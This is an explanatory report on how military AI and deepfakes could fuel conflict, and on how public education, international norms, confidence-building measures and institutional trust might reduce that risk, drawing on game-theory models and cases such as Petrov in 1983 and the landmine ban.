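# Public education, international norms and institutional trust as measures against AI-enabled military and political conflict

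## How AI could lead to conflict, and what education, norms and trust are meant to do

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose term for machines that do tasks people once thought required human intelligence, such as recognising a face or drafting a letter. Armed forces use it to sort through military intelligence, suggest targets and guide drones. Political campaigns, foreign propagandists and private individuals use it to fabricate pictures, voices and video. Military AI could help push two states into a war that neither wanted. Fabricated media could inflame a dispute between states, or turn a country's citizens against each other and against the result of their own election.

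Engineers can lower some of these risks by building more reliable systems. Other measures act on people and governments. Schools, broadcasters and election offices can educate the public, and armed forces can train the people who use military AI. States can agree on norms for what they will and will not do with the technology. Institutions can try to stay trusted enough that people believe them in a crisis.

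### Four routes from AI to conflict

AI may give military commanders bad advice, or give them advice too quickly for them to think it through. This advice usually comes from a decision-support system, which recommends targets or courses of action that a person may accept or reject. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, says such systems are already in use on the battlefield, and fears that commanders short of time will rely on a recommendation when they should wait for a detailed analysis.

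The usual example comes from 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system Oko showed an American nuclear attack on its way. The watch officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction. The incident did not involve machine learning, the kind of AI that finds patterns in data, but Horowitz (2026) retells it in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* because he is worried about the next officer in Petrov's position. An early-warning algorithm would have to learn from simulated attacks, since there is no large record of real ones, and an adversary might hack or spoof it. A military that trusted the algorithm completely might remove the watch officer, or keep one who no longer questions its warnings.

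Horowitz also sets out the opposing case. Armed forces want systems that work, leaders dislike limiting their own options, and an algorithm that spotted a launch sooner would give a president more time to think. Jon Lindsay, in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), is more sceptical still, and jokes that war "at machine speed" will always be ten years away. Paul Scharre, who studies autonomous weapons, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the tempo of combat might one day exceed what humans can manage, though he thought this could take several decades. Even at a slower tempo, a wrong recommendation could lead to conflict if an officer had too little time to check it.

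Accidents are a separate problem, because another government may mistake one for an attack. The worry centres on autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. A drone that searches an area and picks its own target fits this definition, but one flying to coordinates its operator chose beforehand does not. The Los Angeles Times' *Russian drone targeting Ukraine goes astray, crashes into apartment building* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a Russian attack drone strayed from a raid on Ukraine and hit an apartment block in the Romanian city of Galati, injuring two people. Romania belongs to NATO, a military alliance whose members promise to defend one another. A Romanian general told reporters that this was not an attack on Romania, but the president called it an "assault", expelled a Russian consul and closed the consulate.

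Nothing in that coverage suggests that AI steered the drone, and Romania responded with diplomacy. But the case shows that officials in the same government can interpret one crash in two ways. Autonomy would make an innocent explanation harder to prove, because outsiders cannot directly observe how much autonomy a weapon has and, as Horowitz notes, it is difficult to signal that a software failure was an accident. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), an expert named Meserole argues that calming the situation would be exceedingly difficult once a state had taken such an accident for aggression.

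People fear that AI could lead to escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. Escalation is inadvertent when no side intended it, as it would be if a stray drone drew Romania into the war in Ukraine. This can happen without any machine deciding on war. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that escalation could result from interactions among automated systems, human decisions, missing information and pressure to respond.

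Fakes can lead to conflict when reliable information is missing. A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered audio, image or video that shows something that did not happen. In March 2026, several Ukrainian drones heading for Russian ports came down in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Russian media then reported that the three Baltic states had opened their airspace to Ukraine. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) traces this claim to a channel on the messaging service Telegram. After a later incident, Estonia's defence minister said that his country had given no such permission. If someone had backed the claim with a forged recording of an Estonian minister granting permission, Moscow would have had a pretext for treating Estonia as a party to the war, and Estonian officials might have had only hours to prove that they had not granted it. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and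 AI Risk* (2026), a model of how smaller wars could draw in great powers, includes a general form of this mechanism, in which disinformation makes it harder for rivals to negotiate a way out and to build trust during a crisis.

Deception can also do damage within a single country. In 2024 the FBI disowned a video alleging voter fraud in Arizona. It linked the video to a Russian disinformation network and thought it was probably made with AI. People had viewed the video at least 236,000 times before it was taken down, according to *Az FBI szerint kamuvideókkal próbálnak beleszólni a választásba az oroszok* in the Hungarian daily Népszava, which relayed a CNN report. Anyone who believed the video had a reason to reject Arizona's election result.

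Fakes can turn citizens against each other even outside elections. After immigration agents killed Renee Good and Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, invented arrest records for Good and an AI-made picture of Pretti on his knees with a pistol at his head circulated online. *AI fakery is turning fear into a voter suppression tool*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update, reports that mainstream news media and at least one lawmaker spread the picture. The fakes could have given false evidence both to people hostile to the victims and to people hostile to the agents.

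### Where each measure should interrupt a route

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* distinguishes the pressure to escalate from the capacity to back down. A crisis can be high in both, as the Cuban Missile Crisis was. Some measures are meant to lower the pressure, and others to make people better able to stop once a crisis has begun.

Training for military users targets the moment when a person accepts or rejects a machine's recommendation. One way to get this decision wrong is automation bias, which means following a machine's advice when it is wrong. Horowitz gives the example of the Patriot air-defence missile in 2003, when false confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from foe led to deaths by friendly fire. He also cites the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, who divide people's mistakes with automated aids into omission (missing an event because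 the aid did not flag it) and commission (doing what the aid recommends despite one's own training and other good evidence).

Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. A watch officer who has sat through a dozen false alarms might dismiss a true one. The officer's behavior would look the same as Petrov's, and the only difference would be that missiles were in the air. Training that only taught more doubt, or more trust, would therefore replace one error with the other. The goal is what Horowitz calls calibration, where a user's expectations match what the system can do. He would train commanders and senior policymakers as well as operators. He also allows that a little excess doubt may be a useful hedge in detecting a missile attack.

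Education of the general public is aimed instead at people who come across fakes on their phones. The Straits Times' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes an advertisement released by the Republican Party's Senate campaign arm in which James Talarico, a Democratic candidate in Texas, seems to recite his old social media posts to the camera. He had written the posts but never filmed the video, and the words "AI generated" appeared in small type in a corner.

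One way to teach people about such material is prebunking, or inoculation, which means warning them about a false claim or manipulation technique before they encounter it. This requires someone to predict what is coming, which is sometimes realistic. In October 2026, videos making false allegations against Talarico and another Senate candidate, Sherrod Brown, appeared online, using real people's names and photographs. The Clemson University researcher Darren Linvill told reporters that the videos resembled clips a Russian network had aimed at Kamala Harris and Tim Walz two years earlier, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What Are the AI Deepfake Videos Targeting Sherrod Brown and James Talarico?*. An election office could have described the format to voters in September without knowing who would appear in the videos.

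Discernment is a better measure of whether such a lesson works than the number of fakes people reject. It is the difference between the percentage of true items a person believes and the percentage of false items they believe. Suppose a voter believes 70 of 100 true items and 40 of 100 false ones. Her discernment is 70 − 40 = 30 percentage points. After a lesson, she believes 50 of the true items and 20 of the false ones. She falls for half as many fakes, but her discernment is still 30 points because she has become more suspicious of everything.

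General suspicion also makes it easier to dismiss genuine evidence as fake, and the advantage a person gains by doing so is called the liar's dividend. For example, a minister recorded taking a bribe could claim that AI made the recording. The more the public has heard about deepfakes, the more plausible that excuse may sound.

Public education might also matter for military AI, though less directly. Citizens who understand AI weapons could press their governments to limit them, but they could equally decide they want more.

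International norms take effect earlier than either kind of education, ideally before there is a crisis. A norm is an expectation that states share about how they should behave, whether or not it is written into law. When Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons, they stated a norm without writing a treaty. A political commitment is a declaration that states publicly endorse but that does not legally bind them. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US State Department issued in February 2023, is one example. Garcia points out that states face no penalty for breaking such voluntary principles.

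Much of the argument over norms concerns meaningful human control, which requires that a person understand a system, be able to intervene, and answer for its use of force. An officer who approves a list of targets every few seconds, with no means of checking any of them, is "in the loop", but few people would call that control meaningful. Garcia lists what counts as meaningful control among the open questions in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Military practice may also change the standard while the talks continue. McCauley (2026), in *Promise or peril?*, argues that wider use of decision-support systems could itself alter the norms and thresholds of warfare.

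Confidence-building measures are more modest steps, such as a hotline, a notification or a shared procedure, that make a rival's intentions easier to read. For example, the Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union set up notification and information-sharing so that neither navy would misread the other's movements. Horowitz proposes an equivalent for autonomous systems, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) had earlier explored standards for notifying other states about AI-enabled systems. Such measures are meant to keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but a state that explains how its system failed may also reveal how the system works.

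A notification helps only if the other side believes it, and that depends on trust. Institutional trust is the belief that a body such as an election office, army or government will tell the truth and do its job. On the day of the US midterm elections in November 2026, ballot scanners broke down in Westchester County, New York. Officials blamed a program update made after the equipment had passed its tests, and said that workers would count the ballots later. AP's *False accusations and unverified claims quickly spread about Election Day voting* records that posts online called it cheating by Democrats, although the Republican congressman whose seat was at stake said there were "no shenanigans". That rumour did not require AI. A forged video of a poll worker shredding ballots would have made the officials' job harder, but they would still have had to give a true account that people had reason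 to accept.

Trust between states is different from public trust in government, as the Baltic drone incidents show. After the March crashes, all three governments blamed the spillover of Russia's war, and none signalled that it intended to invoke NATO's clauses on consultation and collective defence. AFP's *NATO Jet Shoots Down Stray Ukrainian Drone In Estonia* (2026) reports that in May a NATO jet shot down another Ukrainian drone over Estonia, and Ukraine's defence minister apologised to his Estonian counterpart. Relations between the states held, but in Latvia the government's handling of stray drones set off a political crisis, and the prime minister lost her majority and her post as a result. The Baltic governments were already on Ukraine's side, however, and states give a rival's explanation much less credit.

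Even "trust between states" can mean more than one thing. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, included separate questions on whether international rules help to secure peace and whether China, Russia and the United States behave responsibly. A person could easily trust the rules without trusting these countries to follow them.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The evidence on these measures comes from several disciplines, and its kinds are not interchangeable.

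| Kind of evidence | Example | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory or model | The escalation model in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* | What follows if its assumptions are true | Whether they are true |
| Historical case | Petrov in 1983 | That something happened once | How often it would happen again |
| Vote or declaration | A state's endorsement of the Political Declaration | The position a government takes in public | What its armed forces do |
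| Conduct in recent wars | The use of AI in the Iran and Gaza wars | What armed forces do under pressure | Much of the reasoning, which stays secret |
| Survey | *Beyond Killer Robots* | The attitudes people report | Whether they act on them, or governments listen |
| Experiment | Volunteers judging machine advice with and without training | That one thing caused another, under artificial conditions | Whether the effect survives outside the laboratory |
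| Case report | The Arizona video | That a fake or an accident occurred | How typical it was, and how many people believed it |

Simulated crises do not fit well in the table. In a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) presents as a case study, language models (the systems behind chatbots) controlled eight simulated states. The experiment tested the models without the officers who would read their advice and might ignore it.

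Researchers almost never measure the outcome that matters, which is whether a war or political conflict was avoided. Wars between major powers are rare, and nobody can rerun the 1983 false alarm with a more obedient officer on duty to see whether his superiors would have launched. Horowitz concedes that it is hard to make even a weak empirical claim about AI and nuclear stability. Researchers therefore measure attitudes, votes, errors on a screen or beliefs about a video. Improvements in these measures prevent conflict only if further conditions hold. For example, a training course might reduce the mistakes that officers make in a classroom. To prevent a war, the improvement would have to last when the officers are tired and under fire, and the mistakes it prevents would have to be ones that their superiors would have missed and another state would have answered with force. A year without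 conflict after the course, or after a new declaration, is also weak evidence, because most years would have been peaceful anyway.

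## When a norm can restrain rival states, in theory

Because no court or police force can make a great power keep its word on military AI, a norm can restrain such a state only if its leaders and officers have a reason to follow it. Theorists of international politics have offered three reasons. They may expect that breaking the norm would do their state more harm than good, they may believe that a state like theirs should not break it, or they may come to see following it as safe once each side knows more about the other.

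The view that norms restrain states through the consequences of breaking them assumes that governments compare the likely results of each option and choose the best. March and Olsen (1998), in *The Institutional Dynamics of International Political Orders*, call this a logic of consequences. A defence minister who thinks this way will keep a promise not to automate targeting as long as the likely retaliation or loss of allies outweighs the military gain.

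March and Olsen contrast this with a logic of appropriateness, in which people ask what role they hold, what situation they are in, and what someone in that role should do. An air force colonel might refuse to leave a launch decision to software because she believes officers do not do that, without estimating the consequences. Her training and her idea of the profession matter more to her than threats and rewards.

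Information can matter even to governments that have no scruples and fear no punishment, because states do not know exactly what their rivals can do or intend. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) argue that rules can reduce misunderstandings by making behaviour predictable. For example, if two navies always announce their drone exercises a week ahead, each can recognise the other's announced exercises as routine and notice when one was not announced.

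Most decisions probably mix these motives. March and Olsen discuss the idea that people follow whichever logic is clearer, so they fall back on rules and roles when they cannot tell what an agreement would lead to or how strong each side is. That describes military AI fairly well, since nobody knows how much of an advantage it gives. But the rule has to be clear too, and "meaningful human control" is not clear yet. Another idea is that states enter an arrangement out of self-interest and come to follow its rules from habit as they gain experience of it. March and Olsen offer both ideas as interpretations and do not test them.

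### How a norm spreads

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) divides the life of a successful norm into three stages. In the first, emergence, campaigners called norm entrepreneurs persuade an initial group of states to adopt the norm. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, did this after seeing the battle of Solferino in 1859. He and his colleagues had to persuade commanders not to treat captured medical staff as spoils of war, and the first Geneva Convention followed.

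A cascade begins once enough states have adopted the norm. Others then follow quickly, often without much pressure from their own citizens, because their leaders want to look legitimate, belong, and be well thought of. In the last stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

Women's suffrage is one of Finnemore and Sikkink's main examples. It took campaigners from 1848 to 1930 to win women the vote in twenty states, about a third of those that then existed. Some 48 countries adopted women's suffrage over the next twenty years. Many norms never reach a tipping point, and Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that those that do rarely reach it before a third of states have adopted them. They call this a tentative hypothesis and admit that nobody has explained why tipping happens.

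*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* counts sixty endorsements of the US Political Declaration on military AI, slightly fewer than a third of the United Nations' 193 members (about 64). But endorsing a declaration is much easier for a government than changing who may vote, and it also matters which states have joined. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state "critical" if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. A ban on autonomous weapons that omitted the United States and China would lack critical states.

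The political scientist Margarita Petrova, who studied the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, argues that a norm can gain support *because* great powers oppose it. Such a norm may stigmatise a weapon around the world, but two rivals that both own the weapon could still be unsure whether to give it up.

Finnemore and Sikkink also distinguish whether a norm exists from whether states obey it. The United States showed that it recognised a norm against landmines when it explained why it needed them in South Korea, since without the norm it would have had nothing to explain. Writing a norm into formal rules usually strengthens it, because the rules specify what counts as a violation and how other states will coordinate their disapproval.

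### When each side is tempted to cheat

Suppose two rival states each choose whether to restrain, by having a person decide on every attack, or to automate those decisions. The table shows one state's payoffs in two situations, and the rival's payoffs are symmetric. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | Both restrain | It automates alone | Both automate | It restrains alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
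| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Assurance game | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state gets 1 more by automating, whatever its rival does. If the rival does not automate, the state gets 4 by automating and 3 by not automating. If the rival automates, the state gets 2 by automating and 1 by not automating. So both automate and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if neither did.

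Restraint becomes possible if the states face this choice repeatedly. Suppose that each restrains until it catches the other automating, and then automates permanently. Let p be the chance that a state that automates in a given round is caught. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value a state places on a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. At δ = 0.9, a point next round is worth 0.9 points now.

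A state that cheats for one round gains 4 − 3 = 1 immediately. With probability p its rival catches it, and from the next round on it gets 2 instead of 3, a loss of 1 per round for ever. The expected loss is

p × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = pδ/(1 − δ).

Restraint holds if this is at least as large as the gain of 1:

pδ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, so pδ ≥ 1 − δ, so δ ≥ 1/(1 + p).

A state that cheats undetected faces the same choice in the next round, so if it has no reason to cheat once, it has no reason to keep cheating.

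If detection is certain (p = 1), restraint holds whenever δ is at least 0.5. If p is 0.1, δ must be at least 1/1.1, or about 0.91. A government with δ = 0.8 will restrain itself only if p is at least 0.2/0.8, or 25%. A leader who expects to lose a war or an election soon will have a lower δ, so deterring that leader requires a higher chance of detection.

The formula leaves out false accusations. If there is a 5% chance each round that one side mistakes an accident for cheating, restraint between two states that never cheat will last about twenty rounds on average. The formula also assumes that the cheated state does not notice its own lower payoff, which is plausible if secret automation matters only once fighting starts.

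If a norm lowers a violator's payoff by 1.5 per round, automating alone yields 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint. Automating alongside the rival yields 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 from restraint alone. Restraint is then the better choice whatever the rival does, even for a state that doesn't care about future rounds. The same is true for any penalty above 1.

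The source of that loss matters a great deal. If it comes from foreign condemnation or sanctions, someone has to detect the violation first. With a one in ten chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed 10 for the expected loss to exceed 1. If it comes from officers who think automation is wrong and resist it, no outsider has to detect anything, which is why internalisation would be so valuable for a technology that is easy to hide.

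Condemnation may also stop when both states break the norm. Suppose the 1.5 penalty applies only to a state that automates while its rival restrains. Each state then does best by matching its rival. If the rival restrains, a state gets 3 for restraining and 2.5 for automating. If the rival automates, it gets 1 for restraining and 2 for automating.

### When each side would rather restrain

Some rivals might be in that position without any norm. In the assurance game, mutual restraint is each side's first choice, perhaps because both fear that a machine will start a war by accident. Neither wants to cheat on a restrained rival, since that would yield 3 instead of 4. But restraining alone is the worst outcome, so a state may automate purely because it fears that the other will.

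Let q be the probability a state assigns to its rival restraining itself. Restraining has an expected payoff of 4q + 0(1 − q) = 4q, and automating has an expected payoff of 3q + 2(1 − q) = q + 2. Restraining is at least as good as automating when 4q ≥ q + 2, or q ≥ 2/3.

If q is 0.6, restraining is worth 2.4 and automating 2.6, so the state automates. If a hotline, an exchange of visits or a shared procedure raises q to 0.7, restraining is worth 2.8 and automating 2.7, so the state restrains itself without being threatened or punished. In the prisoner's dilemma without penalties or repetition, the same change in belief would not alter the state's choice, because automating is better by 1 at every value of q.

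But a bare promise may not change the belief. Even in the assurance game, a state that has already decided to automate does better if its rival shows restraint (a payoff of 3 rather than 2), so it has a reason to promise restraint falsely. Reassurance works best when it requires something a liar would rather avoid, such as letting foreign observers watch an exercise.

The same two states could be in different games over different uses of AI. Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, thinks even the United States and China share an interest in avoiding inadvertent war, which makes control of nuclear weapons look like an assurance game. With battlefield drones, I expect something closer to a prisoner's dilemma, since a side that automates alone might win more engagements.

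Horowitz also argues that the nuclear case could get worse if states lose confidence in their second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after suffering a nuclear attack. A state that is confident in this ability has little reason to take risks with AI. But AI could help an adversary track its submarines and mobile missile launchers, and a state that feared losing them might automate to react faster. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system is an example of such automation without AI. According to most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. Experts still disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

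### The problem of inspecting software

The main objection is that software cannot be counted or inspected like missiles. An inspector can count launchers and measure a warhead's container, but two drones that look identical may run different programs, one that waits for a human command and one that does not. A technician could replace the first program with the second an hour after the inspector leaves.

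Limits on AI are hard to verify partly because AI is, in Paul Scharre's description, a diffuse general-purpose technology rather than a countable weapon. Scharre, whom *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* cites, was arguing that "arms race" is the wrong name for the competition in AI. Shoker and colleagues add that even developers often discover what a model can do only by testing it after training.

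They also observe that states dislike agreements that expose their capabilities, and are even less willing to limit themselves without a guarantee that their adversaries will do the same. In 2021, for example, the French defence ministry's ethics committee advised continuing research into autonomy in weapons, partly to counter enemies who might develop such weapons. If the chance of detection falls to one in a hundred, the discount factor in the formula must be at least 0.99, and few governments are that patient.

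One reply is to write norms about conduct that others can see, such as a norm against putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft. It is easier to find out whether a nuclear bomber carries a crew than how its targeting software works. In 2016 Robin Rand, who then headed the US Air Force's Global Strike Command, said he planned for the new B-21 bomber to be crewed and that he liked having a "man in the loop". A similar norm for underwater vehicles would be much harder to check. Vladimir Putin announced an uncrewed nuclear-armed submarine vehicle in 2018, now known as Poseidon, and Horowitz reports continuing controversy over whether it exists.

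Procedures for handling incidents avoid much of the problem. When a drone crosses a border, the state on the other side urgently needs to know whether anyone ordered the crossing and whether to expect another. A prompt answer followed by the drone's withdrawal would be useful evidence, even if that state never saw the drone's code.

The third reply is that states could agree on standards for testing a system before deploying it, and compare their methods without handing over the system. Shoker and colleagues see an opportunity here because research into making models safer is partly separate from research into making them more capable, and AI companies already publish some of their safety tests for that reason. I doubt the two are as separate in weapons, because a missile that distinguishes friend from foe more reliably is both safer and more effective. Publishing a standard also does not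 prove that an army applied it when in a hurry.

These replies make rules about the use of AI more practical, but they do not provide a way to verify a complete ban on software that selects its own targets.

### Proposed confidence-building measures for AI

The proposals that Shoker and colleagues collected come from a workshop hosted by the AI company OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. Participants from AI companies, governments, universities and civil society focused on foundation models. Developers train these models on vast amounts of data, and others can adapt them to many tasks, including military ones.

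Some of their proposals are about talking during or after an emergency. Crisis hotlines would let governments ask each other what is happening, and incident sharing would let governments or companies report failures so that others could learn from them. In the prisoner's dilemma above, these could reduce the chance that a player mistakes an accident for cheating.

Other measures are meant to help people understand the systems in advance. Developers could disclose a model's risks in documents called system cards, and share datasets and the tests they use to evaluate models. Experts from different organisations could carry out joint red teaming, in which they attack a system to find its faults. Officials from rival states could also hold table-top exercises, in which they talk through an imaginary crisis such as a drone accident. This would give them some basis for guessing how their counterparts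 would handle a real one.

The participants also proposed watermarks and provenance records, which help people find out where a picture or recording came from. If a fake recording appeared to show a government granting its airspace to an enemy, the government could point out that the recording had no provenance record, though this would persuade a rival only if genuine recordings reliably carried one.

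Such measures have practical advantages over treaties. They need fewer parties, can start small, and put less of a government's credibility at risk because they are voluntary. Shoker and colleagues note that states can also easily modify them as the technology changes, or discard them. Companies could carry out many of them, since private firms build most foundation models. But a company's disclosure would reveal little to a rival government about what an army did with the model after buying it.

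The most specific military proposal is Horowitz's Autonomous Incidents Agreement, an equivalent of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would create a forum for states to share information about where and how they are deploying military systems that use machine learning. It could build on existing talks between the United States and China about maritime incidents.

If a Chinese naval drone veered towards an American destroyer under such an agreement, the destroyer's captain might already know that China was operating drones of this type in the area. Chinese officers could use an agreed channel to say they had lost control of the drone, and the two navies could later compare their records. After a few minor incidents, each navy would have some idea how far to believe the other's explanations. Finnemore and Sikkink think confidence-building measures may work partly in this way, with repeated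 contact over technical tasks turning into habits of trust.

The agreement would still depend on what states chose to share. A navy could call a deliberate attack a malfunction, or might not report a real malfunction because it was embarrassing. Horowitz himself says that confidence-building measures are no panacea.

### Norms and information in a model of smaller wars

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, published in August 2026, tries to place norms and information within a larger account of how great powers come to fight. Its Model A follows a single smaller war, such as a civil war, through four steps:

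chance of great-power war = rate of smaller wars × chance that great powers join on opposite sides × chance that this escalates × (1 − chance of de-escalation).

Norm erosion affects two of these terms. If states stop respecting each other's sovereignty, great powers will join smaller wars more readily, and if they stop respecting limits on force, those wars will escalate more easily. Bad information affects the last term by making de-escalation less likely.

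Model B concerns the background danger. It multiplies the usual rate of crises between great powers, and the chance that a crisis becomes a war, by an "instability effect" from ongoing smaller wars. A value of 1 means these wars make no difference, and a higher value means they make great-power war more likely. Norm erosion and bad information both raise the value. For example, if armies use autonomous weapons in wars where no agreed rule covers these weapons, the practice may come to seem normal, and great powers may feel freer to do the same.

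The paper makes norms and information priorities for research and intervention because they appear in both models. This argument is limited because we don't know how large their effects are. The ratings express only the researchers' confidence about direction. For example, the researchers judge it "likely" that, as AI advances, great powers will join smaller wars more often and that those wars will escalate more often.

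The rating "likely" fits both large and small increases in risk. As an invented example, suppose that the chance of great powers joining rises from 20% to 30%, and the chance of escalation from 10% to 15%. The product of the two more than doubles, from 0.02 to 0.045. If each chance rose by only a hundredth of its value, the product would rise by about 2%. The paper also does not model how the different pathways affect each other, and its conclusions depend on capable AI reaching smaller states and armed groups.

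Some of the supporting evidence measures something slightly different from the terms in the model. For the escalation rate, the paper cites a study of 58 cases in which great powers had committed to defending allies. The commitment failed in 41.4% of those cases, but a failed commitment is not the same as a war between great powers. To indicate how far synthetic media has spread, the paper cites a finding that 75% of UN peacekeepers say disinformation affects their safety, but that figure includes disinformation that AI didn't produce. The claim that propaganda makes great powers worse at ending crises is partly a hypothesis, extended from research on disagreements between populations and on politics within countries.

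The fact hardest to reconcile with the model is that dozens of proxy wars during the Cold War led to no direct war between the superpowers. The paper's explanation is that the danger was high but people contained it, helped by communication channels, hours in which to decide, and a shared understanding of nuclear red lines. Its evidence includes the 1,152 moderately serious false alarms that American early-warning systems produced between 1977 and 1984. But the absence of direct war is also consistent with the danger having been low all along. In that case, weaker norms and worse information would multiply a small risk, whereas if the danger was high, they could remove the safeguards that prevented a war.

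## What earlier weapons norms and military agreements achieved

Five earlier cases show how far norms and agreements have changed what armed forces do: the non-use of nuclear weapons, the ban on blinding lasers, the ban on landmines, an agreement between two rival navies, and a voluntary pledge about schools. The main questions in each case are what states agreed to, which states stayed out, what armed forces then did differently, and what else could explain the change. The last question is the hardest to answer because states most readily give up weapons they did not much want.

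### Nuclear weapons since 1945

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki in August 1945. This restraint does not rest on a treaty. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons forbids their use, but none of the nine states that have them has joined it.

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that deterrence, or the fear of retaliation, cannot fully explain why nuclear weapons have not been used since 1945, though it is the usual explanation. The United States did not use the bomb again before 1949, while it was the only nuclear power, or later in Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War, against enemies that had no nuclear weapons. Tannenwald argued that a taboo also restrained leaders, who came to see nuclear weapons as a separate class of weapon that a civilised state does not use. In 1953 the US secretary of state,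 John Foster Dulles, wanted to destroy the "tabu" on atomic weapons, which suggests that people already felt it.

Defenders of the deterrence explanation can reply that North Vietnam had Soviet and Chinese backing. Other explanations involve neither taboo nor deterrence. The early American arsenal was small, the jungle offered few good targets, and in 1991 the United States was winning easily without nuclear weapons. Leaders may also have feared the consequences of setting a precedent that others would follow. When officials spoke of morality in meetings, they may have meant it, or they may have been justifying a decision they had reached on other grounds. Later survey experiments suggest that the public's aversion to nuclear use is weaker than the word "taboo" implies.

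Nuclear states also held back from using nuclear weapons in the wars against non-nuclear enemies, so fear of direct retaliation was not their only reason for restraint. We can't tell from those wars how much of the remaining restraint was moral.

Public campaigns probably helped to mark nuclear weapons as different from other weapons. *What the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots can learn from the antinuclear movement* (Levornik, 2018) discusses the 1958 march from London to the weapons facility at Aldermaston, for which the artist Gerald Holtom designed what became the peace symbol. *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) argues that fear of nuclear catastrophe mobilised public support for arms control, and that fear of autonomous military AI could do the same. It draws on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who thought it easier to agree on the evils we must avoid than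 on the goods we hope to achieve.

The article is an opinion piece and does not test its claim against cases where fear had other effects. Fear also led countries to build more weapons. In the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist, and the United States went on to build hundreds of missiles. A public frightened of an enemy's AI might likewise demand more military AI for its own side. People had also seen photographs of Hiroshima, but they have no comparable images of a machine misjudging a radar track.

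The taboo also has a limit that matters for AI. It restrains leaders from using nuclear weapons first, but not from retaliating against an attack they wrongly believe has begun. If Petrov's superiors had believed the false alarm in 1983, they would have thought they were retaliating.

### Blinding lasers

Armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. A laser that can burn out a tank's optical sensors can also blind the crew. In October 1995, states meeting in Vienna banned the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. They added the ban as a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty that restricts weapons that states consider especially cruel or indiscriminate. China, Russia and the United States later joined the protocol.

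Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban on blinding laser weapons in 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross then held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991, at which doctors, psychologists and lawyers described how being blinded affects soldiers. The committee relied on persuading officials and did little to mobilise the public. The United States, which at first opposed a ban, became one of its main supporters.

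The ban covers only weapons built to blind people, as the United States and Britain wanted, so a rangefinder that accidentally blinds someone remains legal. France and Germany had wanted to outlaw deliberate blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the device.

There is no record of an army using lasers to blind soldiers on any scale since the ban. But armies had other ways of disabling soldiers and kept the lasers they valued most, so they gave up little. Early American opposition suggests that some officers did see a use for blinding lasers, which makes the case slightly stronger evidence that the ban restrained armies. The ban also came before the weapons were widely used, so nobody can compare conduct before and after it.

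### Landmines

An anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on or disturbs it, whether a soldier or a child. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits states from using, making, stockpiling or transferring such mines. Canada launched the negotiations outside the United Nations in 1996, after consensus-based talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had produced only weak restrictions. Decisions in the new talks required only a two-thirds majority, and only states that supported a ban could vote. China, India and Russia stayed away. The United States attended, tried to weaken the text, and did not join.

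Public education played a larger part in the landmine ban than in the laser case. Most armies regarded mines as ordinary, useful weapons. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which began in 1992 and grew to more than a thousand organisations, set out to change that view. Its members publicised casualty figures from field hospitals, photographs of amputees, and studies that questioned whether mines affected the outcome of wars. They also published lists of governments that objected to a ban. Princess Diana's visits to minefields brought the subject to people who did not follow disarmament talks. Conditions were favourable, since the Cold War had just ended and several governments already wanted a ban. The campaign's success shows that public pressure can help willing governments, but it is weaker evidence that such pressure can move unwilling ones.

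The Mine Ban Treaty changed its members' behavior. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the campaign's own annual survey, reports that 94 member states have destroyed more than 55 million mines. It lists twelve non-members that make mines or have not ruled out making them, but only four (India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea) appear to be actively producing or developing them.

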